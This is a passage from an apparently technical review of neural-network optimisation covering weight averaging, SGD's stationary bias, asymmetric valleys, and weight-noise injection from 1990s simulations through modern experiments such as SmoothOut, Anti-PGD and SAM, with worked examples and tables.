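Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, showed that for least-squares regression, where the loss is quadratic, the learning rate need not shrink at all. With d weights and a suitable constant rate, the expected excess loss after n examples is at most

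(2/n)·(σ√d + r‖w₀ − w*‖)²,

where σ measures the noise, r the size of the inputs and ‖w₀ − w*‖ the distance from the start to the minimum. The lowest curvature does not appear, so it can be as close to zero as one likes.

Each step in this analysis uses a fresh example, so the loss in the bound is the loss on new data. Averaging can therefore improve performance on new data even if it doesn't find a flatter point. When training reuses examples, as it usually does for image classifiers, the argument applies only to the training loss.

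Neural networks also break the other assumptions. Their losses aren't convex, so the mean of weights from different basins can perform very poorly, as with the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) in the two-weight network. The curvature also varies within a single basin. Early weights are often far from any good solution and pull the mean towards them, so Lakshmanan recommends averaging only recent weights in large-scale training. The theorems are a guide to deep networks only once training stays within a single, roughly quadratic basin.

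### A valley with the same curvature everywhere

The simplest such basin has one weight and the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. Let the gradient noise ξ have mean zero and variance s². Each step is then

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)wₜ − ηξₜ.

If wₜ has variance V, then wₜ₊₁ has variance (1 − ηh)²V + η²s². The two are equal, and the scatter stops changing, when

V = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)).

To find the variance of the mean, rewrite the step as hwₜ = (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)/η − ξₜ and add up T of these equations. On the right, all the weights cancel except the first and the last, and their contribution to the mean becomes negligible as T grows. What remains is the mean of T independent noise terms divided by h, so the mean weight has variance of about

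s²/(h²T).

The learning rate cancels out. Larger steps scatter the weights more widely, but they also shorten the time over which the weights' positions stay correlated, so a run of the same length contains more independent positions to average.

With h = s² = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 1000, single weights have a variance of 0.053 and an average excess loss of 0.026. Their mean has a variance of 0.001 and an excess loss of 0.0005, about fifty times lower. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so averaging can greatly lower the loss without finding a flatter point. Getting the same result from the last weight at a constant learning rate would require lowering the rate to about 0.002, and halving the initial distance to the minimum would then take about 350 steps instead of seven.

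The averaged point here would still be flatter by some measures of sharpness. Moving 0.1 further from the bottom raises the loss by 0.028 when starting at a typical distance of 0.23, but by only 0.008 when starting at a typical averaged weight. A measure based on the highest loss nearby, like the one Keskar and colleagues used, depends on the slope as well as the curvature, so points closer to the bottom are flatter by that measure.

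### Ravines and the best length of window

Averaging is most useful in a ravine. In the ravine ½(100a² + b²), with η = 0.019 and equal gradient noise in both directions, the steady-state formula gives an excess loss of 0.095s² from bouncing along a and only 0.005s² from b. Because a jumps from one side of the ravine to the other, averaging the weights from just two consecutive steps removes 95% of the loss from the bouncing.

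Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, express this as an effective learning rate. The mean of two weights Δ steps apart has the same scatter, for small steps, as single weights from a run with learning rate

η(1 + (1 − ηh)^Δ)/2.

With η = 0.05 and Δ = 100, this comes to 0.025 in a direction of curvature 1 and 0.048 in a direction of curvature 0.015. The averaged weights therefore fluctuate in the high-curvature direction only as much as they would with steps half as large, while the run itself still moves at full speed in the low-curvature direction. In a simulation with these two curvatures, an EMA at a learning rate of 0.05 reached a much lower final loss than the unaveraged run without slowing down, whereas lowering the rate to 0.02 slowed the descent.

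The cost is that the mean lags behind a moving run. The average of the last T weights is about T/2 steps out of date. To see how much this matters, replace the quadratic floor with a steady slope, so that the loss is ½ha² − gb and b can go on growing. Each step lowers the loss along the floor by ηg², so the lag costs about ηg²T/2, while the bouncing that survives the averaging costs about s²/(2hT). Their sum is smallest at

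T = s/(g√(ηh)).

With h, s and η as in the single valley and a floor slope of g = 0.01, the best window is 316 steps.

| Window T | Loss from bouncing | Loss from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0263 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 316 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

A window of 10,000 steps is worse than no averaging. The formula also implies that the best window is longer when gradients are noisier and shorter when progress along the floor is faster, so the window should grow during training as that progress slows.

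The EMA has a similar limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed it on a quadratic loss with independent noise in each direction. They showed that it lowers the steady-state loss without slowing convergence if γ, the share of the old mean kept at each step, is below 1 − ηh for the lowest curvature h. Above that value, the starting point's influence fades more slowly from the mean than from the run itself. In the ravine ½(100a² + b²) the limit is 0.981. With γ = 0.98, their formula predicts that averaging cuts the loss from bouncing along a by a factor of about 1,600 but only halves the loss from b. Because most of the loss came from a, the total still falls by a factor of about 40.

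### Valleys with a gentle side

In a quadratic valley, the long-run mean of the weights is the minimum. When the curvature varies, the mean moves away from it. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated by how much. They assume a strongly convex loss with bounded second to fifth derivatives, and noise that is independent from step to step and varies smoothly with the weights. For small learning rates, the scatter is proportional to √η and the displacement of the mean to η. With a single weight, the displacement is about

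−ηs²L‴/(4h²),

where L‴ is the third derivative at the minimum, the rate at which the curvature changes. The minus sign means that the mean moves towards lower curvature.

For example, the loss eʷ − w − 1 has its minimum at w = 0, where its curvature is 1, and it is steeper to the right of the minimum than to the left. With s² = 1 and η = 0.1, the mean settles at about −0.025, where the loss is slightly flatter, with a curvature of 0.975. The loss there is about 0.0003 above the minimum, and further averaging does not remove this excess.

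The displacement comes from SGD's large steps. Once the run has settled, the weights at any single step have the same expected position as the mean, but their scatter hides the displacement. Someone who wants the exact minimum would treat the displacement as an error, while someone who believes that flatter points do better on new data would want to keep it. Dieuleveut and colleagues remove most of it by running SGD at rates η and 2η and subtracting the mean at 2η from twice the mean at η. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) uses three rates to cancel the η² term as well.

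He and colleagues based their argument for averaging on a much stronger asymmetry. They call a direction asymmetric if the slope is below p on one side of the solution and more than c times p on the other, over some range of distances. They measured a ratio of 15 in one direction through the weights of ResNet-110, at distances between 0.6 and 2. They found directions with a ratio above 2 for every solution they examined, across five image networks and four datasets. But they used random directions whose components all lay between 0 and 1, so no weight decreased, and these may not be typical. They suspect that a major cause of the asymmetry is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network.

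A V-shaped valley shows the effect of the asymmetry. Suppose the slope is 1 to the right of zero and −20 to the left, and the learning rate is 0.05. From −0.025, one step moves the weight to 0.975, and it then takes 20 steps of 0.05 to return. The weight spends nearly all its time on the gentle side, so even without noise, its mean over the cycle is about 0.475, well away from the minimum at zero.

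Now suppose, as He and colleagues do, that the test loss is the same valley displaced by 0.4, with either direction equally likely. The expected test loss is then 4.2 at the training minimum (half of 0.4 plus half of 8), 0.475 at the mean, and about 1.5 for a weight picked at random from the cycle. The mean does best because it is further from the steep wall, although its training loss is 0.475 and the minimum's is zero. Curvature cannot explain the difference, since it is zero on both sides of the V.

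He and colleagues proved both halves of this argument. One theorem shows that moving a suitable distance towards the gentle side lowers the expected test loss. It rests on their shifted-surface assumption and also needs the asymmetry to persist around the solution. The other shows that the average of SGD's weights lies on the gentle side. It covers one dimension and assumes that

- the slopes on both sides are bounded and never approach zero, which rules out a smooth minimum;
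- the gradient noise is bounded, and no larger than the greatest slope on the gentle side;
- the slopes on the steep side exceed those on the gentle side by a large enough factor.

The last condition is demanding because the theorem's inequalities can all hold only if the ratio of slopes is above about 13, and the search across networks guaranteed only ratios above 2. Applying the theorem to one direction of a real network also requires assuming that the loss along that direction keeps roughly the same shape while the other weights change. He and colleagues observed this in an example after the first 40 epochs, or passes through the data.

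If this account is right, "flatter minimum" is a misleading name for what averaging finds. The averaged weights lie in the same basin as the minimum and need not be a minimum themselves, but a plot of the loss around each point can make them look like two minima of different widths.

### Where averaging meets smoothing

A short calculation connects the average of the weights with the smoothed loss. If SGD takes t steps from w₁ to wₜ₊₁ at a constant learning rate η, the mean of the gradients it used is (w₁ − wₜ₊₁)/(ηt). When the weights stay in a bounded region, this mean shrinks to zero as t grows. The batch noise also averages out, so the true gradient, averaged over all the weights visited, goes to zero too. Bach and Moulines use this fact to explain why the mean of the weights is the minimum of a quadratic loss but not of other losses.

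Each weight SGD visits is w̄ + u, where w̄ is the mean and u is the deviation from it. The average of ∇L(w̄ + u) is zero, and this average is the gradient, at w̄, of E[L(w + u)], the loss smoothed with SGD's scatter. The averaged weights are therefore a stationary point of a smoothed loss, which is the kind of point one looks for when training with weight noise. In the exponential valley, the scatter has a variance of about 0.05, and smoothing with Gaussian noise of that variance moves the minimum to about −0.025, where SGD's mean settles.

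The result has two limits. First, a stationary point can be a maximum or a saddle, so if a run hops between distant basins, its average weights may lie on the barrier between them. Second, the result applies only after the run has settled, because the average gradient is not zero while the weights are still making progress.

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, found smoothing in each single step of SGD. Split a step in two: the weights first move along the true gradient to y = w − η∇L(w), and then the batch noise displaces them by −ηξ. From one y to the next, the rule is

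yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηξₜ − η∇L(yₜ − ηξₜ).

On average, this is a gradient step on the loss smoothed with noise ηξ. The learning rate and gradient noise together set the width of the smoothing, so large steps can remove narrow minima that small steps would fall into. Unlike in Anti-PGD, the displacement −ηξₜ stays in the weights, so they scatter more widely than the smoothing alone requires.

Their theorem guarantees that SGD gets close to a target point and remains near it for a chosen number of steps, with probability at least one half. The assumptions are that

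- the curvature of the loss is at most K in size, and the gradient noise has bounded length;
- after smoothing, the downhill direction at every point leads towards the target, with a strength of at least c times the distance;
- the learning rate is below 1/(2K), c/K² and 1/(2c).

The squared distance that remains is roughly proportional to η, so one has to lower the learning rate later to get closer.

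These limits conflict in the rippled bowl ½w² + 0.05·cos(20w). Its curvature reaches 21 and c is at most about 1, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.0023. Removing the spurious minima takes noise of about 0.12 per step. At that learning rate, this noise scatters the weight with a standard deviation of about 1.8, while the outermost ripple minimum is only 0.74 from the centre. SGD therefore escapes the ripples but needs either averaging or annealing to get close to the centre.

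Kleinberg and colleagues tested the condition on the downhill direction in image networks. In two kinds of network, the direction led towards the run's final weights at nearly every stage of training, and also at 100 random points around each stage. This did not hold for a third kind, VGG. The test is partly circular because the target was the run's own endpoint. To address this, they trained 50 runs of smaller networks from the same starting point and compared each run's gradients with the endpoints of all the others. At most 0.1% of the comparisons failed. This is good evidence that the runs shared a downhill direction, but the point it leads towards need not be flat.

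Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, added averaging to this analysis. For small noise, the smoothed loss F is the original loss plus a penalty,

(η²/2)·Tr(H·C),

where C is the covariance of the gradient noise. It resembles the trace penalty from weight noise, except that curvature counts only in directions where the gradients are noisy. If a network fits every training example exactly and there is no other source of noise, C is zero and so is the penalty.

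Their theorem compares the distance of the averaged weights from the minimum of F with D, the typical distance of single weights from it. In the long run, the expected distance of the average is at most the smaller of D and

an error of order η^(3/2) + (e + M·D²)/μ.

Here μ is the lowest curvature of F at its minimum, and e and M limit how far the gradient of F departs from linear. Averaging clearly helps when D is small compared with μ/M but large compared with the other errors. The theorem assumes bounded curvature, noise of bounded variance that does not change too fast with the weights, and a learning rate of at most half the inverse of the largest curvature. To estimate D, Nitanda and colleagues also assume that the gradient of F leads towards its minimum from everywhere. They acknowledge that neural networks are unlikely to satisfy this last assumption perfectly.

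One of their examples is a bowl with a small bump at the bottom. The original loss has two minima, one on either side of the bump, while the smoothed loss has a single minimum at the top of the bump. The average converges to a point near the top, where no annealed run would end up. The theorem is less informative in the exponential valley. Smoothing with one step's noise moves the minimum only to −0.005, but the average settles at −0.025, five times as far towards the gentle side, because the scatter accumulated over many steps is wider than the noise of one. The average gets closer to the smoothed loss's minimum than single weights do, but it does not reach it.

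### Averaging as annealing in disguise

There is a simpler explanation for much of what averaging does. Suppose a run starts at w₀ and makes three steps, u₁, u₂ and u₃. The mean of the three weights it visits is

w₀ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃,

because the first step is part of all three weights, the second of two and the last of only one. A run whose learning rate fell in a straight line would have reached the same point if its gradients had been the same. Sandler and colleagues derived such schedules for several kinds of average:

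| Average | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|
| Equal average of the last k weights | Falls linearly towards zero over k steps |
| Mean of two weights k steps apart | Half the original rate for k steps |
| EMA | Near the original rate, then falling to zero over the EMA's memory |

The algebra is exact, but the equivalence depends on each batch's gradient being nearly the same along both paths. On ResNet-34, an image network, Sandler and colleagues found that the length of a fixed batch's gradient changed by less than 5% over 1,000 steps. The angle between its old and new directions generally stayed below 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). That is close only compared with the gradients of different batches, which were nearly perpendicular. The averaged and annealed runs reached similar losses at different weights.

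The quadratic valley shows where the equivalence fails. Annealing the learning rate linearly from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 steps leaves an excess loss of about 0.0022, compared with 0.026 without annealing and 0.0005 for the average. A rate of 1/(ht) at step t matches the average exactly, because the last weight is then, up to sign, the mean of the noise terms divided by h, with variance s²/(h²T). But this schedule requires knowing h, which differs between directions in a ravine. Averaging works for every direction at once if the window is long enough, which was also the original advantage of Polyak–Ruppert averaging.

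Because of the equivalence between averaging and annealing, a comparison with an unannealed run is very weak evidence that averaging works by finding flatter points. The averaged weights will have a lower loss because the bouncing has cancelled, and they may look flatter on any measure that includes the slope. If large steps had already carried the run into a flatter region, annealing from there would benefit too. A useful test would compare averaging with annealing from the same point of the same run.

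In a symmetrical valley, annealing and averaging both reach the bottom, so there is no difference for flatness to explain. In the V-shaped valley, annealing ends near zero, with the lower training loss, and averaging ends at 0.475, with the lower expected test loss. This pattern also appears in image classifiers when training continues from averaged weights at a small learning rate, as reported by both He and colleagues and Nitanda and colleagues. If averaged weights beat annealed ones on new data despite a higher training loss, that would therefore support the asymmetric-valley account, but not the claim that averaging finds a minimum of lower curvature.

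## Simulations of the 1990s on weight noise and training time

Neural networks built as analogue circuits inevitably have slightly inaccurate weights. In the early 1990s, Murray and Edwards, two electrical engineers at Edinburgh, simulated training with deliberately inaccurate weights and reported that the networks learned faster, did better on new data and were less affected by damage. Most researchers at the time assumed that such errors would harm learning. The simulations provided some of the first direct evidence that weight noise speeds up training.

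### Eyes and letters

The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which pass signals from the inputs through a layer of hidden units to the outputs. Each unit applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (on). One task was to tell whether a 16 × 16 patch of a photograph of a face showed an eye. The other was to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet, each drawn on a 5 × 5 grid of black and white cells.

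The noise was proportional to each weight. At a noise level of 40%, a weight of 2 could take any value between 1.2 and 2.8 with equal probability. As a network's worst output error shrank, Murray and Edwards lowered the noise smoothly to 1%, which let the weights settle. They trained 35 networks at each noise level and tested the eye detectors on unseen faces.

| Noise level | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
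|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen patches classified correctly | 67.9% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |

The gain of 7.6 percentage points is large, although the paper doesn't report how much the 35 networks differed from one another.

To measure training speed, Murray and Edwards trained networks from 1,000 random starting points at each noise level. On the letter task, the mean training time fell for noise of up to about 30%. Above that, training became chaotic and the advantage disappeared. The eye detectors were most accurate at 40%, so the best noise level for accuracy may be too high to speed up training, but the two results come from different tasks. The letter task had no unseen letters to test on, so they tested those networks on distorted versions of the training letters, and the networks trained with noise performed better.

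A mean over many starting points can also mislead. If 950 runs take 400 epochs each and 50 get stuck for 3,000, the mean is 530. If noise cut only the stuck runs to 400 epochs, the mean would fall to 400, although the typical run would be no faster. Murray and Edwards published only the means, so their result could reflect either a general speed-up or an improvement in a few runs with bad starting points. Edwards (1994), in *Analogue imprecision in MLPs implications and learning improvements*, was more cautious about speed than about the other benefits, and reported a better learning trajectory only "under certain conditions".

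### How the noise might speed up learning

Murray and Edwards explained their results by expanding the error function, much as one derives the trace penalty. Let o be the network's output for one example, r the output minus its target, and ½r² the loss. If the noise multiplies each weight wᵢ by 1 + δᵢ, where δᵢ has mean zero and variance σ², the average loss rises by about

(σ²/2) Σ wᵢ² [ (∂o/∂wᵢ)² + r·∂²o/∂wᵢ² ].

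The bracket is the curvature of the loss along weight i, split into two parts that behave very differently.

The first part contains only first derivatives and is never negative. It penalises networks whose output depends heavily on a few weights. For a simple sum, the penalty is ten times larger when one weight contributes 1 than when ten weights contribute 0.1 each. Noise therefore spreads information over the weights, which should make a network less vulnerable to losing some of them. When Murray and Edwards randomly deleted up to a quarter of the weights in their simulations, networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy on the training data than those trained without it.

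This part also favours hidden units that are firmly on or off, because the sigmoid is nearly flat in those states. Small changes in the input are then less likely to switch a unit, which Murray and Edwards believed was why the networks performed better on new data.

Murray and Edwards attributed the speed to the second part, which depends on the sign of the error. If the output is too low, r is negative, so the term lowers the average loss wherever the output curves upwards as the weight changes. Training may then lead to weights with a higher ordinary loss if they lie in a region where the output is about to respond more strongly. They called this a "look-ahead" property and described the effect as sculpting the error surface.

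A single sigmoid unit with one weight w, a constant input of 1 and a target of 1 shows how this works. At w = −3 the output is 0.047 and the slope of the loss is only 0.043, so the unit learns slowly. The first part of the curvature is 0.002 and the second is −0.039, so the sign-dependent part dominates. With 30% noise, the average slope rises about 8%, to 0.046. At w = −0.7, where the slope is steepest, the same noise lowers the average slope by about 0.5%. Noise therefore slightly speeds up learning in a unit stuck on a plateau and has almost no effect on one that is already learning quickly.

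The two parts together do not favour flat minima in general. The second part matters most when the error is large, and it favours negative curvature, which no minimum has. If a network fits its examples exactly, r is zero and only the first part remains. That part does not generally favour flatter minima either, because the noise is proportional to each weight, as in DropConnect. Noise could therefore speed up training, as Murray and Edwards proposed, without making the final solution any flatter.

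Their direct evidence for the mechanism is weak. They plotted the product of the error and the second derivative during training on the letter task, and it shrank sooner with 7% noise than with none. But that product includes the error as a factor, so one would expect it to shrink sooner in any run that learned faster, whatever the cause.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) brought the sign-dependent part back into the debate about flatness with *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. They call the corresponding part of the Hessian the nonlinear modelling error, and note that researchers commonly neglect it because it vanishes once a network fits its data exactly. They argue that the structure of the Hessian, including this part, explains why weight noise often fails to provide the benefits of SAM. Curvature that looks helpful early in training may therefore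 be the wrong thing to regularise for better performance on new data.

### Eight kinds of noise in recurrent networks

Jim, Horne and Giles (1995), in *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, asked which form of weight noise works best. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its internal state back into itself, so it uses the same weights at every step. This creates choices that don't arise in a multilayer perceptron, such as whether to draw new noise for each symbol or once for the whole string.

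The task was to recognise binary strings with an even number of ones and an even number of zeros. A machine with four internal states can do this by tracking whether each count is odd or even. Jim and colleagues used networks with three or four state neurons, which have only nine or sixteen weights per input neuron. They began training with the 31 strings of up to four symbols and added longer ones until the network classified all 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols correctly. The full data set contained all 8,191 strings of up to twelve symbols, and they tested the networks without noise.

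Three choices with two options each gave eight kinds of noise. Each plotted point summarises 500 simulations, a much firmer basis than 35 networks.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the noise to each weight, or make it proportional to the weight | Added noise gave faster training and better generalisation, and the networks tolerated more of it |
| Draw noise at every symbol, or once per string | Drawing at every symbol worked better and over a wider range of noise levels |
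| Remove the previous noise before adding more, or let it accumulate | Accumulating noise worked best at lower levels and over a narrower range |

Six of the eight kinds of noise brought improvements. The networks never converged with the other two, in which a single draw per string accumulated from symbol to symbol. In the additive version, the perturbation at the ninth symbol is nine times the original draw. Fresh draws at each symbol partly cancel as they accumulate, so their typical total after nine symbols is only three times a single draw. The best results came from additive noise with a fresh draw at every symbol, whether or not it accumulated. Accumulation did less harm here than in PGD because the noise built up only over one string.

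Jim and colleagues also found that training speed and generalisation could improve together. In networks with three state neurons, raising the noise from a low level first reduced both the training time and the error on new strings, then increased both. The gain in speed was clearer in these networks than in those with four state neurons, which showed a clearer gain in generalisation.

They had predicted most of this pattern using the same kind of expansion as Murray and Edwards, including its sign-dependent term. They also predicted that proportional noise would do worse, because it acts partly as weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Large weights hold the state neurons firmly on or off, which keeps the network from drifting from the states it has learned. Contrary to one prediction, the kinds of proportional noise that converged all performed about equally well.

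Jim, Giles and Horne (1996) extended the tests to a randomly generated six-state grammar in a longer paper, *An analysis of noise in recurrent neural networks*. They expected the sign-dependent term to help on error surfaces with local minima. They acknowledged that pushing neurons to their extreme values suits tasks with binary inputs and outputs, and that its effect on other problems was unclear.

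*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) gave some support to that doubt. The study added noise to the inputs, outputs, weights or weight changes of multilayer networks, using one classification problem and one regression problem (predicting a continuous quantity). Weight noise improved performance on new data only for classification, while input noise helped with both. One possible reason is that regression needs intermediate outputs, which units that are firmly on or off are less able to provide. Noise in the weight changes had practically no effect on generalisation. That noise stays in the weights, as it does in PGD, so the result fits the later theory that such noise adds no curvature penalty.

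### What noisy training minimises

The expansions of the 1990s describe the average loss of a network with noisy weights. Whether training with noise minimises this average loss depends on the kind of noise.

The reason is that training computes the gradient at the noisy weights but updates the clean ones. With additive noise, a small change to a clean weight changes the noisy weight by the same amount, so the average update follows the gradient of the average loss. With proportional noise, changing the clean weight by s changes the noisy one by (1 + δ)s, but the usual update omits the factor 1 + δ. Murray and Edwards's update rule omits it too, so it does not exactly minimise the error function they expanded.

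*Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) shows that training with added noise minimises the smoothed loss, which is also the expected error of a network with noisy weights. It also shows that the training objective and the expected error differ when the noise is proportional. *A Limitation of Gradient Descent Learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for noise that persists throughout training, and supports it with simulations on a simple regression problem and on handwritten digits.

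Suppose each weight in the two-weight network has independent proportional noise at the 40% level, so that σ² is about 0.053. The average loss is lowest when the product w₁w₂ equals 1/(1 + σ²)², or about 0.90, but training settles where the average update is zero, at a product of 1/(1 + σ²), or about 0.95. Training therefore moves the product only about half as far from its noise-free value of 1 as would be best for noisy hardware.

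In a simpler kind of network the adjustment disappears altogether. A radial basis function network adds up fixed bell-shaped functions of the input, and training changes only how much each one counts. Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, showed that proportional noise of variance σ² raises the expected squared error of such a network by

σ² Σ θᵢ² · (mean of φᵢ²),

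where θᵢ is the weight on the function φᵢ and the mean runs over the training examples. This is a form of weight decay. But the loss is quadratic in these weights, so its gradient is linear and the noise cancels from the average update. Ho, Leung and Sum (2008), in *On Weight-Noise-Injection Training*, accordingly found that training with noise essentially minimises the ordinary squared error and cannot make these networks more tolerant of faults. Any benefit of the noise in a multilayer perceptron must therefore come from the nonlinear way in which its output depends on its weights.

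Proofs that training with weight noise converges came much later than the simulations. *Convergence analysis of multiplicative weight noise injection during training* (2010) proves convergence for training with weight decay. For proportional noise, the decay must exceed a threshold that rises with the noise and the number of hidden units, whereas for added noise any positive decay is enough. *Convergence Analyses on On-Line Weight Noise Injection-Based Training Algorithms for MLPs* (Sum, Leung and Ho, 2012) proves convergence for both kinds of noise with any positive decay, provided that the learning rate shrinks as in the classical theory of SGD. These proofs don't cover the fixed learning rate of 0.5 that Jim and colleagues used, and they don't compare the speed of training with and without noise.

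### Would the speed-up survive better tuning?

Both groups changed the noise and held everything else constant, which isolates the effect of the noise at one setting. But neither paper reports a search for the best learning rate at each noise level, so the results don't show that training with noise works better than a well-tuned run without it. For the stuck sigmoid unit at w = −3, raising the learning rate by 8% would lengthen the next step as much as 30% noise does.

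Murray and Edwards also trained their networks with "virtual targets", Murray's unusual variant of backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. They chose it because it converges faster than ordinary backpropagation, and they described the performance of the two as broadly similar, but they didn't repeat the timing experiment with the ordinary version.

The plateau may have been partly a product of the period's use of squared error, which gives a sigmoid unit very little slope when it is confidently wrong. Classifiers now usually train on cross-entropy, whose slope for the same unit is the output minus the target. At w = −3, the size of that slope is 0.95, about 22 times as large as with squared error, and 30% noise makes it slightly smaller. So for a single output unit, changing the loss removes the plateau far more effectively than adding noise does. Hidden units can still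 get stuck, and the small recurrent networks may have had local minima that a change of loss would not remove.

Neither group averaged weights or measured the curvature of its solutions. Murray and Edwards came closest to testing flatness when they deleted weights, but that experiment doesn't measure flatness. In the two-weight network, for example, deleting either weight reduces the output to zero at both (1, 1) and (4, ¼), although the second minimum is much sharper.

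## Experiments that inject weight noise into deep networks

Since 2018, several groups have tried weight noise on networks about the size of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights, whereas the recurrent networks of Jim and colleagues had a few dozen. They mostly used three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet has more than a million in 1,000 classes. Unlike the simulations of the 1990s, most of these studies measured flatness as well as accuracy.

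### SmoothOut and symmetrical noise

In *SmoothOut*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2018) aimed to counter the tendency of large-batch training to reach sharper minima and do worse on new data. SmoothOut simply adds noise to every weight, drawn uniformly between −a and a. It needs only one gradient per step, so it takes little more computation than ordinary training. They measured sharpness as Keskar and colleagues did, by searching for the highest loss in a small box around the solution. Their box extended 0.0005 in either direction along each weight.

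| Data | Batch | Accuracy without and with noise | Sharpness without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 79.67%, 81.72% | 27.7, 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 77.30%, 80.34% | 117.8, 0.0004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 47.99%, 51.17% | 23.5, 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 44.37%, 48.43% | 62.1, 10.7 |

Every solution became flatter and more accurate. But the two CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise were almost equally flat, yet their accuracies differed by 1.4 points, so this measure of flatness doesn't fully explain the effect of batch size.

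Wen and colleagues kept the settings of the ordinary runs when they added noise. Their results for a stronger network, ResNet-44 on CIFAR-100, depended heavily on the learning rate. After 400 epochs with a batch size of 1,024, the ordinary run reached 68.62% accuracy and SmoothOut reached 70.01%. A higher learning rate alone raised the ordinary run to 71.21%, a larger gain than the noise had given, and at that rate SmoothOut added only 0.46 points. A variant that scales the noise to the size of each filter (the group of weights that detects one feature) had a larger advantage at both rates, but that advantage also shrank at the higher rate, from 3.77 points to 1.64.

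*S-SGD* (Sung, Choi and colleagues, 2020) used two-sided noise, as Zhang, Li and Ju later did. Each step took twice the computation of an ordinary step. The noise had a fixed length and worked best at 40% of the length of each layer's weights. With ResNet-20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.17% to 92.62%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose more, by about 1.5 to 2 points.

To compare flatness, they plotted the error along a line through an ordinary solution and one trained with noise. The ordinary solution had the lower training error but lay close to where the error rises steeply. The noise-trained solution lay nearer the middle of the low-error region and had a test error of 30.52%, compared with 31.74% for the ordinary one. This looks like the asymmetric valley described by He and colleagues, with the noise moving the weights away from the steep side of the valley they were already in.

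### Anti-PGD and why its noise had to stop

Orvieto and colleagues (2022) tested Anti-PGD on CIFAR-10 with a network much like ResNet-18. They used batches of 7,500 images so that batch noise would not obscure the effect of the injected noise. Anti-PGD ended with a lower Hessian trace and a higher test accuracy than gradient descent without noise. PGD did worse than Anti-PGD at every noise level they tried. SGD with batches of 128 was ahead of Anti-PGD for part of the run but finished behind it.

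They measured the trace and the accuracy only after switching off the noise at epoch 250. While the noise is on, the weights hover around a minimum at a distance that grows with the number of weights. Measurements taken there describe the displaced network and could make a flat minimum look bad. Once the noise stops, the weights settle into the nearest minimum, allowing a fair comparison with the minima that other methods find. The final score therefore reflects both the noisy phase and the quiet phase that follows, which removes scatter much as annealing does.

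In another experiment, the noise started at epoch 75, after gradient descent had converged to a poor minimum. Anti-PGD then reached an accuracy close to SGD's, this time with the noise still on, while PGD recovered much less. This is good evidence that noise can move a real network out of a sharp minimum, because the methods shared the same starting point. It is weaker evidence that adding noise does better than good training, because the poor minimum was a result of the very large batch.

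### Depth, width and the size of the noise

In *Noise Injection Irons Out Local Minima and Saddle Points* (2023), Mishchenko and Stich reported that Gaussian smoothing worked very well for training two-layer networks, but that this finding did not carry over to deeper ones.

A rough calculation suggests one reason why weight noise that is harmless in a shallow network can swamp the signal in a deep one. Suppose the noise adds an independent error to each layer's output, with a typical size of 30% of the signal. In a linear network, each layer then multiplies the average squared size of the signal by 1.09. The error has 19% of the power of the clean signal after two layers and about 370% after 18. Normalisation and other features of real networks change these figures, but the error can still build up with depth.

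Weight noise also causes problems in wide networks. Orvieto and colleagues (2023) tested their remedy, adding noise to one random layer at a time, on a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units trained on 1,024 images of clothing. This improved test accuracy, while noise in all layers did not. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, noise in all layers helped only when it was very small. At σ = 0.1 the Hessian trace rose sharply, although the trace penalty should reduce it. Noise in one layer at a time raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points from a baseline of 94.4%, averaged over three runs.

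The size of the noise depends on the unit of σ as well as its value. A common choice is to add noise to each weight with a standard deviation of σ times the norm of the filter it belongs to. With σ = 0.01, the norm of the noise is then about 68% of the filter's norm for a filter with 4,608 weights, but only 5% for one with 27.

*Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026) instead treats each layer's weights as a matrix and separately limits the spectral norm of the noise in each one. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 10 but a spectral norm of only about 0.63. Because the spectral norm bounds the change in the layer's output, it may be a better guide to how much noise the layer can tolerate.

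### Random noise compared with SAM

Weight noise averages the loss over a neighbourhood, whereas SAM looks for the worst point in it. Each step of SAM works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of a batch at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, which is roughly the worst point within a distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch at that point.
4. Go back to w and take the step using the new gradient.

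The two gradient computations have to happen one after the other, so SAM takes twice the computation and twice the time of SGD.

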